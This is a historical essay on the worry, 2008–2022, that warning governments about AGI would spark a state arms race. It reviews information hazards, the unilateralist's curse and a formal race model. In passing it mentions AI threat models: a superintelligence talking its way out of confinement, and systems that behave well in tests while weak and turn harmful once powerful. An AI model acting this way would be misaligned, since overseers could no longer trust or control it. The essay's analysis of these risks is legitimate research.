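# Origins of the fear that talk of AGI would start a government arms race, 2008–2022

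## The fear and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Between 2008 and 2022, a small community of researchers, philosophers and donors worked on the danger that such a system would escape human control. Many of them also worried that governments, if they grasped what AGI could do, might seize the technology or race one another to build it.

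In its simplest form, the fear is that warning a government about AGI in order to make it safer may make it more dangerous. The fear rests on the beliefs that AGI would give its owner overwhelming power and that officials do not yet believe this. Warnings could convince them, and they would then want to get AGI first. The resulting race would leave less time and care for safety.

### The organizations

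Much of the thinking came from two small research groups and one large funder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, was a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area funded by donations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000, and its staff studied how to prevent smarter-than-human machines from doing harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. FHI was funded by research grants and private gifts, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed within it.

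Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and mainly gave away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became the largest funder of work on AI risk, and its grantees included MIRI and FHI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that the subject would be a major priority that year. He gave at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years.

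People and ideas moved easily among MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky relied on his reviews of AI forecasts. Karnofsky also drew on conversations with Daniel Dewey, a former FHI researcher. He took a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom and considered a survey Bostrom had helped run the most useful one available. A worry that appears at all three organizations may therefore have only one origin.

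### What each step needs

The first step requires one owner to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up in time, which Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage. The usual route to such a lead is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in capability once AI systems can improve AI. If several companies or countries build AGI within months of each other, it may transform the economy without giving anyone control of the world. The owner must also be able to control the system, or at least think so, yet the people giving the warnings regarded control as an unsolved problem.

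Officials' disbelief matters only if it would have lasted. Bakerlee and Alexanian make a similar point with numbers in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for people taking a course on pandemics. They imagine a design for a biological weapon that everyone will know about in ten years anyway. Publicizing it today means the world is exposed to it for all of the next thirty years instead of twenty of them, an increase of half. If everyone would have known about it in two years, the increase is only about 7 percent. Similarly, briefing a defense ministry about AGI changes little if the ministry would soon have worked out the stakes by itself.

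A warning about AGI contains two claims: that the system would be very powerful, and that it would endanger everyone, including whoever builds it. For the warning to start an arms race, the listener has to accept the first claim and discount the second. This is plausible enough, since a general who has spent a career around hazardous weapons may treat the danger as an engineering problem. But a listener who accepts both claims has much less reason to hurry, because the system could kill him even if his side wins the race.

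A government will also want AGI first only if a rival looks likely to get it. Officials could instead ignore AGI, propose a treaty or ban the work at home. Those who want to compete need engineers and computers, or the legal power to take over firms that have them. Even a selfish state may do better to wait. Bostrom (2011) argued in *Information Hazards* that a country far ahead in military technology can lose by pushing further. If secrets leak faster as the gap widens, new weapons may speed up both sides without lengthening the lead.

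LessWrong, the online forum where much of the community argued, has an entry on AI arms races that gives the standard reason for the last step. If the benefits go to the group that builds the system while the risks fall on the whole world, builders have an incentive to trade safety for speed. The entry adds a separate danger, that the winner is a human ruler who behaves badly. All this assumes that making a system safe slows builders down. The fear also depends on a race between governments being worse than whatever would have happened otherwise, which might well have been a race between companies, and the entry leaves out that comparison.

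Someone who gives each of the five steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole chain about a 17 percent chance. That is too high to ignore if the chain ends in catastrophe, which may be why people who doubted several of the steps could still take the fear seriously.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who talked about "the arms race problem" could mean any of four things. The racing claim is that competitors for AGI will cut safety in order to be first. The seizure claim is that governments that see AGI coming will monitor, nationalize or steal the leading projects. The ignition claim is that telling governments how powerful AGI could be would itself start or hasten a race between states. The worry about premature regulation is that alarm would lead governments to restrict AI early and badly.

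Suppose four people discuss the matter in 2014. An economist expects AI companies to cut corners to compete with one another, but thinks governments are too slow to take over a laboratory, respond to a warning or pass any law. She accepts only the claim about racing. A historian expects the military to take over the leading laboratory once a working system exists, whatever anyone said beforehand, and expects no race after that because only one project would remain. A diplomat thinks a briefing in Washington would soon lead Beijing to start a rival program, but that both states would build in their own laboratories, leave private firms alone and test their systems very carefully. A computer scientist thinks AGI is a century away, sees nothing yet to race for or seize, and fears only that frightened legislators will require licenses for ordinary research.

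They would also give different advice. The economist would see no danger and little use in talking to officials, and would try to get the companies to agree on safety among themselves. The diplomat and the computer scientist would both keep quiet, but the computer scientist's reason would have nothing to do with a race between states. Silence toward government is therefore poor evidence that someone held the ignition claim, unless the person also gave that claim as the reason.

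### Attention hazards

The fear that talk of AGI would start a government arms race is a special case of the idea that true information can do harm. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others come from general ideas, since a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may not need a blueprint. An attention hazard arises when "the mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already public.

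An adversary has to search among many ways of doing harm without knowing which will work best. In Bostrom's example, defenders who constantly talk about viral attacks may signal that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. The better defenders are at identifying their worst weakness, the more their discussion helps the adversary.

Talk of AGI fits this description better than it fits the others. By 2008, decades of books and films had made the idea impossible to keep secret, so a cautious person could at most avoid drawing more attention to it. The fit is imperfect because Bostrom's adversary wants to do harm and lacks a method, while an official in the AGI story may want only to protect the country. The harm arises when officials in two countries both act this way.

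Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing rather than suppress the information, because its benefits may far outweigh its harms. He added that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, since an adversary who notices the secrecy infers that the secret is valuable. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to supply more. This would suit an official who has heard about the power of AGI but not about the problem of controlling it. The same paper openly calls AGI an existential risk and describes how a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level in virtually all domains, might talk its way out of confinement.

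In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a physicist who discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and wants colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the discovery. The term "information hazard" meanwhile came into common use. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* observed that many effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) knew and referred to the concept.

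### The al-Qaeda memo

The example people usually give of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior al-Qaeda leader, sent to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, on April 15, 1999. It does not come from Bostrom's paper. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul and published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reproduces the passage. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, dangerous as these weapons were, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he explained, by saying again and again how worried it was that anyone could make them with little difficulty from ordinary materials.

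The memo is real, and its wording supports the story. Bakerlee and Alexanian, who use it as their first example, go slightly further than the memo does. They write that al-Qaeda only became aware of biological weapons "and began pursuing" them because of the enemy's warnings. The memo mentions only awareness, although al-Zawahiri and Atef did start a program the following month. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), a paper mostly by FHI researchers, also states that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the program, but it cites a secondary source instead of the memo.

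George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to the sarin attack that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out on the Tokyo subway in 1995. On that view, a demonstration prompted the interest rather than a warning. The Combating Terrorism Center cites the memo against Tenet's account and suggests that the warning came from the US defense secretary William Cohen, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and explained what that much anthrax could do to Washington. Both accounts could be partly true. Al-Qaeda's program had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the microbiologist whom al-Zawahiri first relied on never obtained a pathogenic strain of anthrax.

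Another weakness of the memo as a guide to AGI is that al-Zawahiri reported hearing that the weapons were easy to make, whereas people who warned about AGI stressed its power. Hardly anyone thought AGI would be easy to make.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons, is a closer case because it involves a state. Lewis and colleagues write that Japan learned from the ban that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that this inspired the program Japan used in the Second World War. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the FHI philosopher, repeats the story. If it is right, even an attempt to control a weapon can make governments want it, and asking them for a treaty is no safer than asking them for a research program.

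But Lewis and colleagues also argue that people can share easily discovered information widely when the possible misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because those misusers probably know it already or soon will. Publicity is riskier when there are many unsophisticated misusers. Major governments are few and have their own analysts, so by this rule a public warning about AGI should add little risk. A defender of the ignition claim would answer that officials had access to the idea all along, and that the only thing missing was their attention, because they did not take it seriously.

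### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who thinks a warning would do harm cannot prevent it alone, because others may give it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper, describes this problem, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the full model. In it, several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if they estimate that its value is positive. The decision then falls to the most optimistic person, who is likely to be too optimistic.

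Take the case of briefing a defense ministry about AGI, and suppose that the briefing would in truth do harm, with a value of −1. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To act wrongly, a person needs an error above +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. With *N* people, the chance that at least one of them acts is

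1 − 0.84^*N*

This gives about 50 percent for four people and 82 percent for ten. Nobody in the example is selfish or reckless, or even biased on average.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. These people could pool their evidence, or each could require a higher estimate before acting. Under one set of assumptions, the right threshold rises from 0 for a single person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. They could also defer to the group, for instance by acting only if they think most of those able to act would approve. The slogan was "comply in action, defy in thought." Under this principle, anyone thinking of raising AGI with a government should first ask their colleagues, and not go ahead if most object.

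Bostrom and colleagues raised an objection to their own proposal. They doubted that universal conformity would have done good on balance in the past, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They replied that successes may be more memorable than failures. A later post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, took the concession as grounds for rejecting the principle. Bostrom and colleagues also left open whether the real or imagined vote should include everyone AGI would affect, or only the people able to brief a ministry about it, who were a tiny part of that public.

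The arithmetic also depends on people's errors being independent. Members of this community read the same essays and moved between the same few organizations, so they probably tended to make the same errors. If all ten people made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong briefing would fall back to 16 percent.

More important, the model does not show whether a briefing is harmful. That needs a separate argument, such as the chain of reasoning about a race. Suppose instead that the briefing is worth +1 and that any one member of the group can block it. The briefing then goes ahead only if all ten members judge it worthwhile, and the chance of that is about 18 percent. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse with the sign reversed. Deferring to the most cautious member would block a useful warning to government about as often as letting each member act alone would allow a harmful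 one.

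## 2008–2013: Arguments and a model that states would race for AGI

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early account of strategy for AI risk in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, because a single defector can ruin them. Others need a majority, such as most of a legislature or most of the world's countries. Local strategies need only enough talent and money in one place.

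In this scheme, government action is a majority strategy, a kind Yudkowsky thought slow and unreliable. A political movement can take decades, and most achieve nothing. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but still far easier than bringing about global political change. He did suggest two laws, one requiring researchers to report publicly how they meant to keep their AI friendly and another penalizing researchers whose AIs did damage. But such laws would be enough only if a few careless researchers could not do worldwide harm. If the first AI past some threshold of intelligence decides the outcome for everyone, laws that most researchers obey hardly help.

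Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he planned for them. He thought someone would then have to build a friendly AI "on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard." This is already a race, but between AI projects in general. His discussion of strategy does not describe states competing for AGI or an army taking over a laboratory, and it does not advise anyone to keep officials uninformed.

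Yudkowsky distrusted politicians. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that this made it dangerous (Yudkowsky, 2003). Someone who believes that would avoid Congress even if there were no other country to race against. A group that hopes to build the first friendly AI itself has another reason to keep governments out, because it thinks it would do the job better. People still argue over whether it would. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later exchange on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one participant expected an international project to do no better than "MIRI-of-2010" would have done, and probably much worse.

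### What a short lead is worth

States have a strong reason to race only if coming first is worth far more than coming second. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog in late 2008 about whether coming first would matter that much, and MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computers could speed up improvements to computers, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools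 depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Knowledge also spreads to others, and he thought this was why farming and industry had given their pioneers a much smaller advantage than the first forms of life had over their rivals.

Yudkowsky thought AI would differ because an AI that does research can work on itself. He imagined a state that was the first to run human-level researchers on computer chips and had a one-day lead. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, the researchers might speed themselves up to a hundred thousand times human speed in the first hour and a million times in the second, which is fast enough to do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. The state could publish its method so that others could keep up, but it would have to trust every one of them not to keep a further improvement secret.

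Hanson's examples all involve people who kept thinking at the ordinary human rate, so they are weak evidence about machines that think faster. Yudkowsky's example assumes nanotechnology that nobody had, and it leaves little time for experiments that faster thinking would not shorten. But if defense officials gave Yudkowsky's scenario even a modest chance of being right, they might not want to be a day behind another country.

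### Expropriation and self-fulfilling wars

Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Singularity Institute, brought the role of governments into the debate with a guest post on brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that can do those people's work. Once it costs less to run an emulated engineer than to hire a human one, a project can put millions of copies to work on making emulations cheaper. A government-backed project could use much of the nation's computing power for this. If a private firm did it and this became known, Shulman wrote, governments would "use national security laws to expropriate the technology".

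That is the seizure claim, stated plainly. Shulman thought it absurd that a firm might be left alone, and less likely than governments knowingly letting private citizens build and keep nuclear missiles. He also described how a firm might raise money and computing power quietly, and said he had looked for ways to avoid hostile attention because of the danger of expropriation. The firm could sell music, games and books made by its emulations without revealing where they came from, or approach a few dozen billionaires anonymously.

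By 2008 an argument for hiding AGI from governments was in print, but it had nothing to do with starting a race between states. Shulman instead said he preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the leading developer's motives, and he favored open and coordinated development "so that arms races and deadly mistakes can be avoided."

In another guest post, the economist James Miller wrote that the first emulation would be slow and enormously expensive but would convince everyone that cheap ones were coming. Governments would then "devote trillions to bot Manhattan Projects". The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down to make the machines safe, but each would do better by taking large risks, whatever the other did. Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try and the Americans could go slowly, but he doubted this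 would happen.

In Miller's account, a working machine that anyone can see sets off the race. If he was right, researchers who kept quiet could at most delay it until the first demonstration.

Hanson answered with a post called "Total Tech Wars". He argued that every new technology has winners and losers, so people can describe any of them as a war. He also argued that a total war is self-fulfilling, because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. He warned against starting one through "sloppy discussion of it as a possibility" and asked people not to take such talk by others as strong evidence of those people's intentions. He added that governments had already wasted a great deal of money on projects to win technology races for their regions.

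Hanson's concern about loose talk is the closest anyone in the debate came to the ignition claim, though he doubted that AGI would give anyone a decisive lead. He feared that such talk would persuade people of something false, whereas those who later held the ignition claim feared that accurate talk would persuade governments of something true. When Yudkowsky asked whether it was "true but forbidden to speak" that an unfriendly AI with a large enough lead would take over the world, Hanson replied that he was not suggesting forbidding anyone to speak of anything.

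Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total tech war" itself, which he thought "might spark violence even in the near term". His own term was "winner take all". He then distinguished three ways that progress might go:

- If progress is smooth, nobody comes to dominate, even if the participants share nothing.
- If progress is somewhat steep, a participant can pull ahead when technology is not shared, but sharing prevents it.
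- If there are cliffs, someone will make a discovery that offers the option of taking over the world, whatever everyone agreed beforehand.

Self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the middle case, Yudkowsky said. He put nanotechnology there and AI among the cliffs.

Yudkowsky answers Hanson on whether talk can turn AI into a winner-take-all technology, but he does not settle whether talk can bring more people into the contest. No government will be tempted to race for an advantage it has not noticed, so someone could accept all of Yudkowsky's argument and still worry about drawing attention to that advantage.

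### From a lead of months to an AI Manhattan Project

By 2009, several authors had called for laws to slow AI down so that there would be time to make it safe. Critics replied that the laws would fail because countries would compete, and some pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman asked how far that comparison holds. He pursued the question with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later worked at FHI, in a long abstract of 2011 for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*.

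Shulman and Armstrong began by setting aside military robots. A country that falls slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a sudden acceleration in the invention of everything else could upset the balance. If an intelligence explosion made research a hundred times faster, a country with a three-month lead could make 25 years of progress at the old rate before its rival began. They thought a gap of many technological generations was much more likely than a gap of one to let a country safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

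They then asked whether gaps of months or years are realistic. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the United States even though its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain took seven even though it had officially taken part. With gaps like these, the leader in AI could make its monopoly permanent far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly by force.

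A state might therefore "launch an AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years alone with advanced AI. States that distrusted their rivals, or wanted the power for themselves, would have strong incentives to push research forward and to put any system capable of an intelligence explosion under government control. In this argument, the size of the prize leads governments both to race and to take control of the work rather than leave it to a company. The argument looks weakest in assuming that a state could get that time alone, because a nuclear-armed rival that saw the project coming would have strong reason to threaten the leader before the work was finished, while the rival's own weapons were still a credible threat.

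All of this applies, in their words, "If states do take AI potential seriously". They did not discuss what would make states do so, or whether publishing the argument might help. The ignition claim would fit there, and its absence suggests that in 2011 two of the people who had thought hardest about an AI arms race did not consider the subject too dangerous to write about.

Shulman and Armstrong used a 2010 overview of the intelligence explosion by the philosopher David Chalmers. In a footnote, Chalmers recalled discussing the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. The consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, despite its dangers, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood what an intelligence explosion could do.

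The cadets had heard that AGI would be dangerous as well as powerful, and they still did not want to stop its development. They preferred a risky American system to a risky foreign one. This is only a small anecdote, and cadets do not set policy, but it counts against the hope that a government will hold back if it is fully warned.

### Shared accidents and treaties

Shulman and Armstrong also contrast AGI with nuclear weapons on the risk of accidents during development. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but went ahead after informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. The episode therefore reveals little about what leaders would do if the danger were substantial and the weapon would decide a war.

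The danger from AGI might well be substantial, since a system could behave well in tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was powerful. Shulman and Armstrong thought people could very probably avoid such disasters with plenty of time and one careful, centralized effort. A race would take away both, because only the winner gains from speed while everyone shares the risk.

They gave an example of how safety might slow development. Extra computing power would let an AI think faster or run as many copies, which would speed up progress, but people could no longer follow in detail what the system was doing. They also expected the countries most optimistic about the risk to take the lead. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the optimist gains by acting.

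Shulman and Armstrong thought countries racing for AGI would have more to gain from a treaty than they do from nuclear arms control. A country can live with a new nuclear power because deterrence works fairly well and allies offer protection. It has no such defense against a rival's AGI accident, or against a rival that achieves complete military dominance. But a treaty would be hard to verify and enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, whereas AI research needs skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout every member country. Other states can punish a country they catch building warheads, but a country that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish.

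A ban would also give up large economic and medical benefits to avert a distant danger. Shulman and Armstrong thought that governments would demand strong evidence of a near-term risk before agreeing to that. They saw more promise in agreements that slow the work, impose stricter safety measures and share the benefits, and suggested that early AI systems might help enforce them. But as with the Geneva Protocol, proposing such a treaty might itself make governments want the technology.

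### The case for a government program

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that the United States should fund research into friendly AI. He was replying to Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed that humanity give up the technologies leading to superhuman machines. Joy wanted scientists to swear something like a Hippocratic oath. McGinnis answered that many scientists would refuse, and that governments would not let their scientists keep such an oath because computing mattered too much to national defense.

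He considered a treaty hopeless. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to stop nuclear programs, and AI would be even harder to stop because there are many routes to it and someone can do the research "in a garage". If the United States alone gave up the work, less scrupulous countries would have more reason to pursue it.

McGinnis wanted a government program like the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and came with suitable safeguards. He ruled out detailed requirements, and doubted that a prize would work, because the government did not know what a friendly AI would look like. The program would start small and grow if it produced results. A friendly AI with a head start could then help guard against less friendly ones. In a footnote, he contrasted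 his proposal with the position of the Singularity Institute, which seemed to him to want the government to stay out.

His essay gives a good reason to doubt that a warning about AGI would change much. States were already pursuing AI for ordinary military purposes. The United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and its defense research agency was spending billions on projects that needed more computing power. If this competition leads toward AGI anyway, safety advocates lose little by speaking up and may get some of the money spent on safeguards.

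McGinnis was much less worried about the technical problem than Yudkowsky or Shulman. He thought a machine indifferent to people would be far easier to fix than a malevolent one, because programmers could have it weigh human values. If that is very hard, his panels might fund faster progress and safeguards that do not work. He also trusted the United States and other advanced countries to be more careful than the rest, and did not consider how the Chinese government would view an American friendly AI program.

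### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument about speed and safety into a small mathematical model, which Bostrom also described in a book the next year. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

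A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is small, the teams are so close in capability that skimping slightly on safety decides the race.

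Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* on average, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra victory gains the team *se*. The cut therefore brings in *εse*/*μ*. It also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway and now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which comes to *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

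*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' formula. With *μ* = *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams choose *s* = 1/5 and the chance is 80 percent.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to go just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. If it stays back, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It is indifferent when

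*s* − *Δ* = *s*(1 − *e*), and so *s* = *Δ*/*e*

The leader can be this safe without tempting the second team to overtake, and completely safe if *Δ* is at least *e*, which also matches the paper. With two teams and *μ* = *e* = 1, the gap between them averages 1/3, so the leader's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also treat the case in which each team knows only its own capability. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

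| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The table is more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting, because nobody has measured *μ* and the columns for *e* = 1 describe teams that consider a catastrophe no worse than a rival's success. In every row, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. Halving the enmity between two uninformed teams removes the danger entirely in the model.

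### What counts as information

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams do more harm on average when they know how capable their rivals are, an effect the paper calls an information hazard. Knowing that a rival is close behind tempts the leader to cut corners, while knowing that it is far behind reduces that temptation. This result does not support keeping quiet about AGI's potential, because the model assumes from the start that every team knows AI would be very powerful. It does not cover officials who have yet to enter the race and are hearing for the first time that AGI could transform the world.

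The model therefore supports the racing claim. It bears on the ignition claim only if talk adds competitors or makes them more hostile. In the model, two companies with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5 that know nothing of each other's capabilities run no risk of disaster. If warnings bring in two governments and raise everyone's enmity (*e*) to 1, the four teams face a 75 percent chance of disaster. That increase comes entirely from the example's assumptions about what warnings do. If warnings instead led the two companies to trust each other more, or to merge, the risk would stay at zero.

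In the model, government seizure of laboratories could even reduce the risk. If two countries have three laboratories each, with *μ* = 1, an enmity of 0.5 among all six, and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If each government takes over its three laboratories and merges them, only two teams remain. The risk then falls to zero if enmity stays the same, and to 50 percent if it doubles. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge, although they did not discuss nationalization. Someone who believed the model could thus fear a race between states and still welcome a takeover of laboratories by their own government.

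The model draws every team's capability from the same range, but a state with a Manhattan Project budget might start far ahead of the companies. In the fully informed case, a team with a large enough lead can choose complete safety and still win, and Miller hoped the United States would be in that position. Every team in the model also knows the true level of danger. In Shulman and Armstrong's account, the boldest competitors take the lead partly because they underestimate the danger, and a race among people who make that mistake would be worse than the table suggests.

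Readers raised other objections in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model. One pointed out that each team in the model picks a safety level once and keeps it, whereas real leaders might spend much more on safety once they believed their current work could kill everyone. Learning how capable their team was might then make them more careful, contrary to what the model implies. Another reader thought "arms race" was the wrong term, because competitors in an arms race try to stay ahead the whole time in case of a fight, while in the model only who finishes first matters. Someone replied that companies were already competing to have the best AI at each stage, because weaker systems are useful too. If so, a government might join the race for those weaker systems without ever believing in AGI.

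### Whether safety slows a project down

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected that safety and capability may not trade off. The model subtracts safety from a team's score, but some of what makes an AI safe also makes it useful, since nobody wants to buy or deploy a system that ignores its instructions. A reader in the same online discussion made a similar point about ordinary software. A system that lets in harmful programs soon stops working for its owner, so developers need some safety just to have a product.

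In the model, a larger *μ* represents a weaker trade-off, where cutting corners gains a team little compared with the natural differences in ability. Teams then have less reason to cut corners. With *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams become completely safe when *μ* reaches 2, and five teams when it reaches 5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested steering research toward kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage.

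The objection is strongest for faults that show up in everyday use. It is weaker for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, because its owner sees nothing wrong and has no commercial reason to delay. Looking for that kind of fault takes time, and so does running a system slowly enough for people to follow what it does, so a competitor who skips both will get ahead. If Brundage were right about these precautions as well, a race between governments would be no more likely than a slow project to end in an accident, and the remaining worry would be what the winner did with the power.

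## 2012–2014: The question of whether to keep quiet

Before 2012, people who expected governments to race for AGI mostly published their reasons without asking whether publishing them was wise. James Miller, the economist who had predicted "bot Manhattan Projects" in 2008, wrote *Singularity Rising* (2012) for the general public. He argued that an obedient machine of vastly superhuman intelligence would be far more useful to a country than atomic weapons, because the first country with one could shut down all its rivals' AI projects. He thought countries that understood this might develop AI at full speed even if they knew that haste could destroy the world.

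Miller illustrated the point with speeches by an imaginary American president to his generals, and later posted several of them in the comments on the LessWrong version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In one, the Chinese program has only twenty software engineers, so the CIA has little hope of penetrating it. The president has considered having each side monitor the other, but expects both to show inspectors a fake program while continuing the real one in secret. He tells his generals to proceed quickly. In another, he orders them to bomb the Chinese laboratories, which are on track to finish a few months before the American ones.

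In the bleakest speech, the president's advisers estimate a 20 percent chance that the Chinese AI will exterminate mankind, so he calls the Chinese premier, tells him everything the Americans know and urges him to slow down. The premier denies having a program and probably thinks the call is a trick. The president admits that he would have been willing to lie to the premier even if the Chinese machine were as safe as his own. He then orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs.

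This warning fails because it comes late and from a competitor. Researchers who belonged to neither program and warned both governments decades earlier might have been more credible. But an official who read Miller's book would also learn how valuable the first machine would be.

### A friend's objection

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, raised the question of publicity in December 2013. His essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* appeared on LessWrong and on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group he helped found. He began by arguing that unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, they would not let private AI research go on indefinitely, and that the US military would at some point confiscate a project from a company such as Google. A private project might escape if an intelligence explosion took everyone by surprise,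 if the developers hid for long enough, or if they moved to a country where nobody could take them over.

Tomasik then made the racing claim, citing the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and added that hostile countries would be more inclined to use AI as a weapon. If international hostility makes AGI more dangerous, he suggested, donors may do more good than it appears by funding charities that reduce hostility. He listed arms control, better verification methods, stronger international institutions and less nationalism as possible remedies, and wondered whether GiveWell would study the field.

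He had mentioned this to a friend, who warned that if the idea of AI arms races became too widely known, governments might take the concern more seriously and start the race earlier, leaving less time to prepare and to work on friendly AI. Shulman and Armstrong's papers had not plainly stated that talk of an arms race could start one.

The friend worried about publicizing the race, which is a little different from publicizing AGI. Officials who hear only that AGI would be powerful may forget about it, but hearing that other countries are likely to compete for it gives them a reason to act soon. The objection also assumes that the extra years would be well spent. In 2013 very few people worked on friendly AI, so losing a decade of their work might matter less if the same warning persuaded governments to fund many more researchers.

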